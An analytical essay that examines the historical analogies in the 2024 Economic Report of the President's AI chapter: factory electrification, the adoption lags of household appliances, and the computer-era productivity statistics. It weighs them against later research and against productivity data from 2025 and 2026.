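# General-purpose technology history in the AI chapter of the 2024 Economic Report of the President

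## The 2024 report and the idea of a general-purpose technology

The *Economic Report of the President* is a yearly account of the US economy and the administration's economic policy, which the president sends to Congress. The Council of Economic Advisers, the White House office that advises the president on economics, writes the report. The 2024 edition came out on March 21, 2024, when Jared Bernstein chaired the Council. The Council counts it as the 78th since the office opened in 1946 (Council of Economic Advisers, 2024). Six of the seven chapters cover full employment, the economic outlook, population aging, housing, trade and clean energy, and the seventh covers artificial intelligence.

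That chapter, the Council of Economic Advisers' *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, runs from page 243 to page 290. It begins by describing AI as a way to make predictions, broadly defined. For example, a language model predicts words, and a harvesting machine uses sensor data to predict when a fruit is ripe. The chapter then discusses what keeps firms from adopting AI and when the effects of adoption might appear in productivity statistics. A long section on labor markets ranks occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how central the tasks AI might perform are to each occupation. The rest covers institutions: ownership and liability, competition, unions and training, and the data government would need to track AI's spread.

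Historical passages fill about four of the chapter's 48 pages, including their charts, and appear mostly between pages 252 and 261. They cover the slow spread of household appliances, the move of factories from steam to electric power, the late arrival of computers in the productivity statistics, and old forecasts that machines would put people out of work. These passages are the Council's grounds for expecting AI's eventual effects to go beyond the uses people have found for it so far. The concept of a general-purpose technology connects the historical examples.

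### How a general-purpose technology works

A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, improves over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes new products and processes easier to invent. The idea took its standard form in Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau restate the three features in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005). Economists use the term complementary inventions for the new products, processes and ways of organizing work that a technology needs before it yields its full benefit.

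The three features reinforce one another. If chip makers cut the price of computer chips, a bank that could not justify an automatic teller machine at the old price can now build one, though it has to design the machine, write the software and reorganize the work of its branches. The bank's orders enlarge the market for chips, which gives chip makers a reason to invest in better ones. Better chips make a new application worthwhile in an unrelated industry, and that industry's orders pay for the next improvement. Improvement speeds up as more sectors adopt the technology, because each adds to the demand that finances improvements for all the others. The total effect therefore includes both the savings on the first tasks and the value of applications that nobody had thought of when the technology appeared.

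Bresnahan (2002) writes in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* that information technology "is enabling", meaning that it has little value without useful applications. A better computer moves the economy's invention-possibility frontier, the range of things its users could invent, but the users still have to invent them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had already concluded that a chip maker and a bank that uses its chips will each invest too little and too late if they deal only through ordinary sales, because neither collects the other's gains.

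### The Council's case that AI qualifies

The Council of Economic Advisers states flatly on page 255 that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and computers. It cites Bresnahan and Trajtenberg for two hallmarks of such technologies, improvement over time and complementary inventions, but leaves out a third, wide use. It infers from AI's similarities to earlier general-purpose technologies that AI's effects are likely to be larger and broader than its first uses would suggest.

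Wide use was the hardest of the three features to demonstrate in early 2024. A few pages earlier, the Council reports that adoption was low in many industries and skewed heavily toward large and young firms. But elsewhere it says that AI has possible applications in most industries, and that many firms that never adopt it directly still buy advertising, navigation or recommendation services that run on it. The case for wide use therefore rested partly on indirect use and partly on expected future use.

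The Council supports its classification of AI as a general-purpose technology by citing an article on the productivity J-curve by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021). Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes the working-paper version, in which the three economists call general-purpose technologies "the defining technologies of their times" and stress the large, often unmeasured investments that they require. The economists study how official statistics handle those investments. They assume from the start that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the citation adds authority to the Council's claim but does not test it.

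The chapter contains some evidence of its own. For continuing improvement, the Council cites foundation models, which developers train on very large volumes of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Such general models seem to conflict with the view, held by economists since Adam Smith, that growth comes from specialization. The Council answers that specialization goes only as far as its costs allow. Training a large model is so expensive that building a separate one for each purpose seldom pays, while adapting a general model is cheaper. This is a sensible explanation of why one system can serve many industries, and it is at least as relevant to wide use as to improvement.

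The evidence on complementary inventions is thinner. The Council writes that some products and services have AI at their core, but that firms have yet to update many of the systems they could redesign around it. It cites Babina and colleagues (2024), who found that firms investing in AI show signs of more product innovation but no evidence yet of process innovation, the kind that comes from restructuring operations. In the Council's account of factory electrification, the largest gains came from such restructuring. AI in 2024 had therefore met the product half of this test, which was arguably easier than the process half.

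### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, published a year later, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) examine more fully what class of invention generative AI belongs to. Two of the four authors work at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and two at the Federal Reserve Board. Martin Baily chaired the Council of Economic Advisers from 1999 to 2001. The paper covers only generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code, because the authors consider "AI" too broad a term for a coherent discussion of productivity. The Council's chapter has a wider scope, from autocorrect to self-driving cars.

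| Class | How it raises productivity | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | One improvement spreads until the market is full | Faster during adoption, then back to the old rate; the level of productivity stays higher |
| Dynamo (general-purpose technology) | The core technology keeps improving and users keep adding inventions | Faster for longer, as new applications follow one another |
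| Microscope (invention of a method of invention) | Research becomes cheaper or more effective | A sustained increase |

A hypothetical example shows the difference between the light bulb and the dynamo. Suppose an invention lets every worker who has it produce 5 percent more per hour, and it takes ten years to reach everyone. Growth runs about half a percentage point a year faster for those ten years and then drops back, as with the light bulb. If users meanwhile devise a second application worth another 5 percent, and then a third, the extra half point lasts as long as new applications keep coming. Baily and colleagues describe the dynamo this way, as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects.

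They apply the same three criteria as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, and find wide adoption the hardest to establish. The Census Bureau's survey put the share of US firms using AI at about 9 percent, while the consulting firm McKinsey put it at 72 percent. Differences in the samples and questions explain much of the gap. The Census Bureau surveys 200,000 firms, few of them large, and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. McKinsey surveys mainly big corporations and counts AI use in any business function, including marketing. About 40 percent of workers had used generative AI, which seemed to put them ahead of their employers. More recent figures are higher. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) gives a share of roughly 17 percent of firms in the Census survey for March 2026. It also cites a Gallup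 poll from late 2025 in which half of US workers had used AI at work, though only 13 percent did so daily.

Baily and colleagues find the case clearest on the criterion of continuing improvement. They require a rise in productivity, meaning more output from the same inputs, so a model that scores higher because its developer spent more on chips and data does not qualify. They therefore look for falling costs. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Computing power that cost $1,163 on a 2007 graphics chip cost $20 on a comparable chip in 2024, a fall of 24 percent a year.

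Their examples of complementary inventions include programming assistants, software that connects models to robots, and ChatGPT itself, which put a conversational interface on an existing model. Some of their other examples are weaker. JPMorgan Chase's contract-review software, which the bank credited with saving 360,000 hours of work, was in the news in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so it belongs to an earlier kind of AI. The four economists are about as guarded as the Council was about the reorganization of firms, saying that changes such as centralizing a company's data may cost many older firms too much.

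The case for seeing generative AI as a microscope rests on what it can do for researchers, such as filling gaps in imperfect images, analyzing text and drafting papers, and on signs that they use it. Tasks typical of scientists accounted for 6.4 percent of the prompts people sent to Anthropic's Claude model, though scientists made up only 0.9 percent of employment. But the tasks that Baily and colleagues tie most closely to discovery accounted for only 0.9 percent of prompts, and heavy use does not show that research has become cheaper. The four economists had also cited a study reporting that AI greatly accelerated the discovery of new materials, but they withdrew it from their evidence after the author's institution questioned its veracity.

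Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for making further discoveries, like the microscope. The June 2025 version cites "substantial evidence" for this, while the peer-reviewed article of 2026 cites "suggestive evidence". In *Generative AI* (2026), they find "clear signs" but expect the rise in productivity to take a long time. These findings support the Council's classification more than the inference the Council drew from it, because the classification doesn't determine how large the effect will be or when it will come. Growth from older information technology may be fading, and generative AI would have to make up that loss before overall growth rose. Firms may also build too much capacity too soon, as railroad companies did in the 19th century. The central forecast in Baily and colleagues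 is therefore modest, with a noteworthy contribution to the level of labor productivity, or output per hour worked, and a wide range of outcomes for its growth.

### Precedents for policy

The chapter again draws on history in its advice to policymakers, usually in a sentence or two. On the opening page, the Council of Economic Advisers asserts, without a source, that early decisions about a technology have a greater influence on its eventual impact. Later it urges the government to learn from past cases in which new technologies "were not regulated to promote competition at the outset", but names none. The closest it comes to support is citing Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1986) for the point that an inferior technology can win out even in the long run when a dominant firm favors its own products.

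The claim is plausible, but it fits poorly with the history of electricity. If the largest gains come from inventions that nobody foresees, the people who write the first rules know least about what they are regulating. The Council partly concedes this when it says that many of AI's uses and their consequences are still uncertain, but it treats that uncertainty as a reason to act, because parties cannot write contracts for situations they cannot imagine. The Council does not use Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's finding that makers and users both invest too late, which would have been a stronger argument for early policy.

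The chapter has only one historical sentence about institutions in general. The Council writes that "strong but flexible institutions" were necessary for the Industrial Revolution, citing the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2008), and that the details of American institutions will likewise determine how widely AI spreads and who benefits. It does not explain which institutions mattered during the Industrial Revolution or how, so the comparison supports the view that rules matter but gives no guidance on which rules to choose.

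The legal precedents are more specific. US copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and judges have adjusted the doctrine as technology changed. In recent decades they have asked how far a new use transforms the original, an approach that allowed for internet search. The Council cites the 2015 appeals court ruling in *Authors Guild v. Google*. Tort law, which governs liability for harm, changed repeatedly with mechanized transport and factory production. The Council calls such adaptations encouraging but leaves open whether existing law can be extended to AI. It sees an advantage in settling liability beforehand, for instance for autonomous systems that unexpectedly hurt someone, because firms then know what they are liable for. One internet-era rule is already hard to apply to AI. Online platforms are mostly not liable for content that they serve but do not create, and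 a system that summarizes an article and posts the summary arguably both creates and serves content.

The Council also draws on two precedents for government action. GPS came out of public research and now underlies many AI applications, and the Council cites it as a reason for federal agencies to develop AI for their own needs. The second precedent comes from trade. Import competition hurt some local economies for many years, and a federal program called Trade Adjustment Assistance retrained people who lost jobs to it. Benjamin Hyman (2022) found that the program raised participants' cumulative earnings by tens of thousands of dollars, though the benefit of the new skills may have faded with time. The program stopped taking new beneficiaries in July 2022, after Congress declined to renew its funding, and the Council suggests reviving it and expanding it to cover workers displaced by AI.

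## Past cases of slow adoption: factories, appliances and cars

The Council of Economic Advisers presents its main historical case, the switch from steam to electricity in factories, in one paragraph on page 255. In its account, steam power required tall factories arranged around the shafts that drove the machines. Even after electricity became cheaper than steam, factories switched slowly and unsteadily, because replacing machines took a lot of capital and saved only a modest amount. The largest gains came later, when firms could lay out and locate factories differently, which required new buildings, new power plants and more time. The chapter discusses steam only as the technology that electricity replaced and does not describe how steam itself spread, although that history bears on the Council's argument.

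### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change from what engineers and manufacturers wrote at the time. In a typical 19th-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts passed through holes in the ceilings to connect the shafts on different floors, and other belts ran down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were working. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory.

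The first electric factories kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill gained a better source of power, a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor did not change. Small workshops saved money by switching to electricity because small steam engines wasted fuel, but steam was generally still cheaper for large factories in the early 1890s.

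During the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. They could switch off a group that had no work, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. They also had more freedom in designing buildings. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory in Connecticut had shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been awkward to power with belts from one main shaft.

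In the last step, manufacturers put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. Individual motors usually cost more to install than group drive, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, and total motor capacity could be five to seven times as large. They saved energy and the labor of tightening belts, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. The larger benefit was that manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where belts had been, and extend a department without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker, summarizing manufacturers' reports on electric driving, wrote that output often rose 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figure is probably high, since the people who reported results at engineering meetings tended to be enthusiasts.

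Part of this gain was possible in old buildings. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into its existing space. But a manufacturer who wanted materials to move in a straight line needed a long, uninterrupted floor. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright 2003) describes the single-story plants that resulted, which were cheaper to build because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Machines also needed redesigning, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to individual motors.

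Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. By Devine's figures, motors supplied less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Factories did not usually give each machine its own motor until the 1920s.

### Where the Council's account is loose

These figures support the word "slow", but they don't show an unsteady rise. After 1899, the electric share grew by 20 to 28 percentage points each decade.

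The Council's explanation for the delay is partly right. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 article the Council cites, as blaming "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". That is close to the Council's point about capital, but the obstacle was the whole plant more than the machines, because an electric motor could drive the machines through the old shafts.

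The chapter does not discuss the supply of electricity. According to David and Wright, electrification gained momentum in 1914–1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. Factories generated 64 percent of the power for their own motors in 1909, but by 1919 they bought 57 percent of it from utilities. For many factories, then, electricity was not yet cheap during much of the delay in adoption, and some could not buy it at all.

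The Council cites Richard Du Boff (1967) for the gains from location and layout. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *New Technologies, Productivity, and Jobs*, summarize Du Boff's argument differently, saying that electricity allowed smaller machines and lowered the fixed cost of using energy. Devine's evidence only partly supports the Council's wording. Steam did not strictly require a tall building, because shafts ran horizontally along each floor, although a compact building kept the shafts short and reduced friction. Electricity did not end tall factories either, since one early electric plant, in Providence, Rhode Island, had seven stories.

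The phrase about locating factories "next to steam plants" is also misleading, because the steam engine was normally part of the factory. Electricity let a firm generate power at a waterfall or coal depot and use it somewhere else. Damron (2025) points out in *Gains from Factory Electrification* that steam had already made factories less dependent on rivers.

The history of steam power further complicates the Council's argument. According to Devine, switching from water to steam involved far less factory redesign than electrification did. Yet steam also spread slowly, and Damron cites recent research that attributes this to switching costs and to the money owners had already sunk in water power. A technology can therefore spread slowly even when adopting it doesn't lead to a major reorganization.

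### How much electrification raised productivity

The first evidence for large delayed gains is their timing. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in US manufacturing, meaning output relative to labor and capital combined, grew by 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which is consistent with a widely useful technology being the cause. But David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had reason to hire more carefully, keep workers longer and organize their time better. Studies that Damron cites attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to electrification.

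Damron studied individual mills rather than national totals, using state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Electrified mills produced 13 percent more per worker than the others, but this may be because better-run mills electrified sooner. Damron therefore compared the change at each mill after it electrified with the change at mills that had not. Labor productivity rose by 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent. The method accounts for lasting differences between mills, but not for other changes that coincided with electrification, such as a new manager.

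Mills that ran entirely on electricity gained much more than those that combined it with steam or water. This fits the Council's account, but these were different mills, so better management could explain some of the difference. The evidence for reorganization is also indirect. The reports contain no floor plans, so Damron infers new layouts by ruling out other explanations. Extra machinery explains little of the gain, and electrified mills neither ran more night shifts nor made noticeably better cloth. A second dataset of 1,140 plants in other industries adds some support. Established plants gained less from electrifying between 1915 and 1920 than a comparison of all electric and non-electric plants would suggest, perhaps because many of the best layouts were in new buildings.

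Damron found that factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant or had more capital. These findings suggest that some owners would have switched earlier if they could have bought the power or raised the money.

Fiszbein and colleagues challenge the standard story more directly. Using data on industries in large US cities from 1890 to 1940, they compared energy-intensive industries with less energy-intensive ones, both in cities near hydroelectric plants and in cities far from them. If electricity raised productivity, energy-intensive industries near cheap power should have pulled ahead, and they did so early. By the early 1900s, having one hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometers gave an energy-intensive industry a 5 percent advantage in labor productivity over a less energy-intensive one, and the advantage had more than doubled by 1920.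 A revised version of the paper, *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), describes the gains as rapid, "in contrast with established narratives", and finds that organizational changes quickly followed.

This is consistent with the slow national figures, since most cities had no cheap hydropower, but it changes the explanation for them. If factories reorganized promptly once they could get cheap electricity, the price of power held the economy back more than the difficulty of rebuilding did. The Council, however, draws its lesson for AI from the difficulty of rebuilding.

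Evidence from other countries is mixed. Fiszbein and colleagues report that Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) found no productivity gains from the spread of electricity in Britain, Germany, France or Japan, and none when they compared British industries with one another. A decade earlier, David and Wright had described a pattern in Britain and Japan much like the American one. British manufacturing productivity grew by 0.6 percent a year before the First World War and by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, and capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. In Japan, growth roughly doubled in the 1920s and then fell back. Because this evidence rests on timing, it is weaker than a comparison across industries and only partly counters Ristuccia and Solomou's findings. The American gains may still have been unusually large because of the country's labor market.

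Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) questioned whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They studied patents from the 1920s and the later patents that cited them, and found that chemical inventions influenced a wider range of fields than electrical ones. But patent citations only measure an invention's influence on other inventors, not changes made by its users, such as a mill owner rearranging the looms.

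The chapter's paragraph on electrification also leaves out the uneven effects on workers. In the cotton mills Damron studied, pay rose by about 4.5 percent for the best-paid men and 3.5 percent for the best-paid women, while the lowest wages did not change. Fiszbein and colleagues found that middle-skill craft jobs declined as a share of employment. According to Miguel Morin, electrification in the 1930s reduced employment in the concrete industry.

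### Microwaves, toilets and cars

The Council uses household appliances to show how widely adoption lags, the times between a technology's invention and its widespread use, can vary. Citing the website Our World in Data, it writes that more than 90 percent of American households had a microwave oven within 30 years of its invention, while flush toilets took more than 100 years to reach the same level because they depended on running water.

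The Council's figure for the microwave is plausible only with a late starting date, such as 1967, when Amana introduced a countertop model for households. The American company Raytheon developed the microwave oven in the mid-1940s and at first sold large, expensive models to commercial kitchens. Thirty years later, few American homes had one. Counted from the invention, the lag is closer to half a century, and much of that time was spent making the oven small and cheap enough for a home kitchen.

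The claim about toilets is better supported. Alexander Cumming patented a flush toilet in London in 1775, and many American homes still had none in 1940. The explanation is also sound, although a toilet needs a sewer or septic tank as much as running water. A microwave, by contrast, plugs into existing wiring. Microwaves did spread faster than toilets, but the Council exaggerates the difference by measuring the microwave's adoption from a date about twenty years too late.

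The car example is more about reorganization than speed of adoption. The Council writes that cars and the interstate highways changed where people lived, in addition to increasing the number of trips. It cites a 1983 book chapter and an article in *Smithsonian* magazine, but the economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow (2007) provides stronger evidence. He estimated that each new highway through a central city reduced that city's population by about 18 percent. Suburbs had been growing since the days of the streetcar, so highways sped up an existing trend.

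### AI adoption by people and firms

Trying a chatbot requires only a phone or computer and an internet connection, which most people already have. In this respect AI is more like the microwave than the toilet, and personal use has spread quickly. In the Gallup poll, half of US workers had used AI about three years after ChatGPT appeared, while electric motors took about 36 years from their first factory use to reach half of drive capacity. The two measures are far from equivalent because a worker who has tried AI once counts as a user.

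By the Census Bureau's count, firms have adopted AI more slowly. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the 2026 economic report, instead emphasizes speed, saying that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption are doubling every few months.

None of these figures shows whether firms have reorganized their work. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot in an otherwise unchanged job is roughly like the Taftville mill, which put a new motor on its old shafts. A customer service department that lets a model issue refunds, one of the Council's examples, has gone further, especially if it redesigns the remaining jobs around the cases the model can't handle. A survey that asks only about use counts both as adopters. In 2024 the Council had evidence of new products but not of new processes, and wider use alone is not evidence of new processes.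 A better test, modeled on Damron's comparison of fully and partly electrified mills, would compare the gains of firms that redesign a process around AI with those of firms that add AI to the old one.

The Council names several obstacles to AI adoption that remain even after a firm subscribes to a chatbot. Many firms have never collected the data an AI system needs, and collecting it is a slow investment, much like installing plumbing. Predictions can be wrong, which matters more where mistakes have serious consequences. People who supervise a mostly reliable system may stop watching closely. Some uses are worthwhile only when others adopt them too, as with self-driving cars that communicate with one another.

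Early adopters in both periods chose the easy cases. Printers and textile makers were among the first to use electric motors because they needed cleanliness and a steady speed. Credit card companies were early users of AI for detecting fraud, where they had plenty of data and could easily measure the cost of a mistake. Suppliers also helped both technologies spread. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Cloud computing companies and AI consultants now do similar work, though they charge for it.

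If the price of power was the main reason electrification was slow, as Fiszbein and colleagues argue, AI could raise productivity sooner than the Council's analogy implies, because access to it is already cheap and widespread. If the main obstacle was rebuilding factories, cheap access will not be enough. Rapid improvement in AI may also give firms a reason to wait, since the White House expects future systems to be very different from today's, and a firm that reorganizes now may have to do it again. Manufacturers who had electrified early faced a similar choice when motors for individual machines arrived, and some never made the second change. A former employee of a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that an electric motor turned the factory's old line shafts until 1962.

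## National statistics on computers, productivity and jobs

Factories and appliances show how slowly people can adopt a technology. The Council of Economic Advisers uses the computer to illustrate another delay, the productivity lag between a technology's spread and a visible rise in productivity statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", an observation that economists call the Solow paradox.

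The Council responds with figure 7-3, a chart of growth in US labor productivity outside farming. Each point is a five-year average, which smooths out short-term swings. The period in the title is 1975–2010, though the axis runs to 2020. Labels mark the first mass-market personal computer, the invention of the World Wide Web and the widespread adoption of the internet. The Council concludes that computers raised productivity growth, but only after a delay, and that the gain may have required the internet. It also concludes that the gain was a level shift, meaning that productivity stayed higher but growth returned to its old rate.

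### When the computer boom came

The Council writes that faster growth appeared "roughly two decades later". This comes right after the sentence about Solow's remark, so a reader would count from 1987 and arrive at 2007, after the boom had ended. Economists usually date the acceleration to about 1995, only eight years after the remark, and its end to about 2004. Two decades is about right if the count starts with the first mass-market computers, such as the Apple II of 1977. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, the working-paper version of the article the Council cites, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) place Solow's remark "roughly two decades into the IT era", which would make the lag from the start of that era to 1995 nearly thirty years.

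AI's lag also depends on the starting date. A San Francisco Fed (2026) letter by the bank's president, Mary Daly, compares the timelines of AI and electricity. It places the foundations of AI in the 1930s to 1950s, data-driven machine learning in the 1990s and ChatGPT in 2022, with question marks for the date when AI transforms production. AI has already taken longer than the computer did if the count starts in the 1950s, but only four years have passed since ChatGPT came out.

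Widespread internet use cannot have started the acceleration in productivity, because only about one American in ten used the internet in 1995, though it may have prolonged it. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000) attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to information technology as a whole, as businesses bought much more of it and computer makers became more efficient.

The evidence for a level shift is better. Labor productivity grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year before 1995, 3 percent a year from then until 2004, and 1.5 percent or less afterward. Nine years at the faster rate left output per hour about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The Council words this badly when it writes that productivity "eventually returned to its earlier trend". It must mean that growth returned to its earlier rate, because if the level had returned to the old trend line, there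 would have been no lasting gain.

Other things may have contributed to the slowdown. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022), a set of lecture slides, reports that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of the 32 member countries it covers from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Many of them never had a computer boom like America's whose end could explain the slowdown. A level shift also does not fit well with the Council's view of computers as a general-purpose technology, since new applications of such a technology are supposed to keep growth high for longer.

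A single national series like the one in Figure 7-3 can show when growth changed, and it makes a large, immediate effect of computers unlikely. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot show what growth would have been without computers or separate their effect from everything else that changed in the 1990s. The Council makes a similar point in its section on jobs, saying that limited data make it hard to attribute effects to individual technologies. A footnote there cites John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke (1997), who could not distinguish the apparent effect of computers on wages from that of pencils. Workers who used either one earned more, probably because both were common in better-paid office jobs. Researchers get better evidence when a policy brings a technology to some places before others and they can compare the two groups, as Anders Akerman and colleagues (2015) did with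 a broadband program in Norway.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can also mislead because they omit some of what firms produce. Economists calculate total factor productivity by subtraction, using a formula that Brynjolfsson and colleagues take as their starting point:

Output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labor's share × labor growth) + total factor productivity growth

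The shares are the fractions of the value of output that go to capital and to labor. Suppose capital's share is one-third and labor's is two-thirds, and capital grows by 3 percent and labor by 1.5 percent. Each then contributes one percentage point to output growth. If output grows by 3 percent, the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity.

A firm that adopts a new technology also has to train its workers, write new procedures and reorganize departments. Much of this intangible investment is left out of official output, although the workers and equipment used for it count as inputs. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing. Later, the new skills and procedures help produce goods that statisticians count, but the productivity formula doesn't include those skills and procedures in capital, so measured productivity growth is too high. The error goes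 away once intangible investment and the stock of intangible assets settle into steady growth.

In an invented example, a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work, and output falls to 90 units. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 110 units. The last column is based on the assumption that the redesign is worth the ten units those ten workers would otherwise have made.

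| Stage | Units officially counted | Units including the value of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 110 | 110 |

Measured labor productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 22 percent, from 90 to 110. With the redesign included, productivity stays level and then rises by 10 percent.

The Council presents this as a measurement problem that might explain the computer data "instead of a delayed effect". That is a mistake, because the example contains both a measurement problem and a delay. Even perfect statistics would show no gain until the redesign was finished. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that complementary inventions cause real delays as well as measurement errors.

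The Council also describes only the first half of the curve, when official statistics record the costs but not the benefits. The second half matters for reading figure 7-3 because part of the boom after 1995 may have been a rebound like the one from 90 to 110. If so, the true gain was smaller than it appears in the chart.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) use stock prices to estimate the value of intangible assets, which the Council calls "unmeasurable". If a company buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, investors presumably believe it has also built something worth up to $2 million, such as a trained staff. The economists found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above its official level when they counted the intangible assets connected with computer hardware and software.

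Market value can also rise because a company has gained a monopoly or because investors are too optimistic, so the estimate depends heavily on stock prices being right. The same economists applied their model to AI, but Syverson called those results more speculative. The reliance on stock prices is probably a bigger problem now, since the method would count any excess enthusiasm for AI companies as intangible assets.

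### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

In early 2024 the Council saw no immediate effect of AI in the productivity statistics. Growth has since been faster than in the 2010s. Labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.2 percent in 2010–2019, according to *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Average productivity in 2025 was 2.1 percent higher than in 2024, according to official figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The increase over the year to that quarter was smaller, as the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity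 up 2.1 percent* indicates.

Quarterly productivity figures are a poor guide to the trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9 percent. In March 2026 the Bureau raised this to 5.2 percent because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. Growth fell to 1.8 percent in the next quarter. The March revisions also raised the estimate of average growth in the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

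That revision was as large as the effect many forecasters expect from AI. Economists at the Canadian bank BMO report that most private-sector estimates of generative AI's contribution to labor productivity growth are between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. An effect of that size could go unnoticed in the national figures for years. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI and benefits from high expectations, expect around 1.0 to 1.2 points a year, down from an earlier estimate of 1.8. A gain that large should be easier to see.

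Total factor productivity has grown less than labor productivity. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. Using data through the end of 2025, they estimated a 57 percent probability that the economy was in a high-growth period based on labor productivity, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity. They suggest that workers have been getting more equipment and software, while the economy has become only a little more efficient.

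The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s. When Abdelrahman and Foerster cut off their data at 1997, the model gave similarly uncertain evidence of a boom that is obvious in hindsight. This makes the weak signal from total factor productivity less discouraging. But they chose a comparison period that they knew had ended in a boom, and they do not report how often similar signals were not followed by one.

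### How much of the gain comes from AI

Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated in January 2026 to chair the Federal Reserve, called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" in an interview quoted by GlobeSt (2026). Academic economists in a *Financial Times* poll dismissed his claim that the AI boom would allow lower interest rates, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. Economists could reject that claim and still believe that AI was raising productivity. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale University, told Quartz that the productivity data were "really, really noisy".

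Several other explanations fit the same figures. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, points to tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment. Both removed workers from relatively low-productivity jobs, which raises average productivity even if the remaining workers become no more productive. In November 2026 the economists in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed the latest gains to strong output and slow growth in hours worked, and did not mention AI. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so this mostly restates the definition rather than explaining why companies could produce more with so little hiring.

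Spending on AI also raises output before anyone uses AI productively, because building a data center adds to gross domestic product even if the center never proves useful. *The Economist* cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard University, another former chair of the Council, that data centers and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. The true contribution is hard to measure because, according to Federal Reserve economists quoted by Axios, the national accounts have no separate entry for AI and the United States imports much of the equipment.

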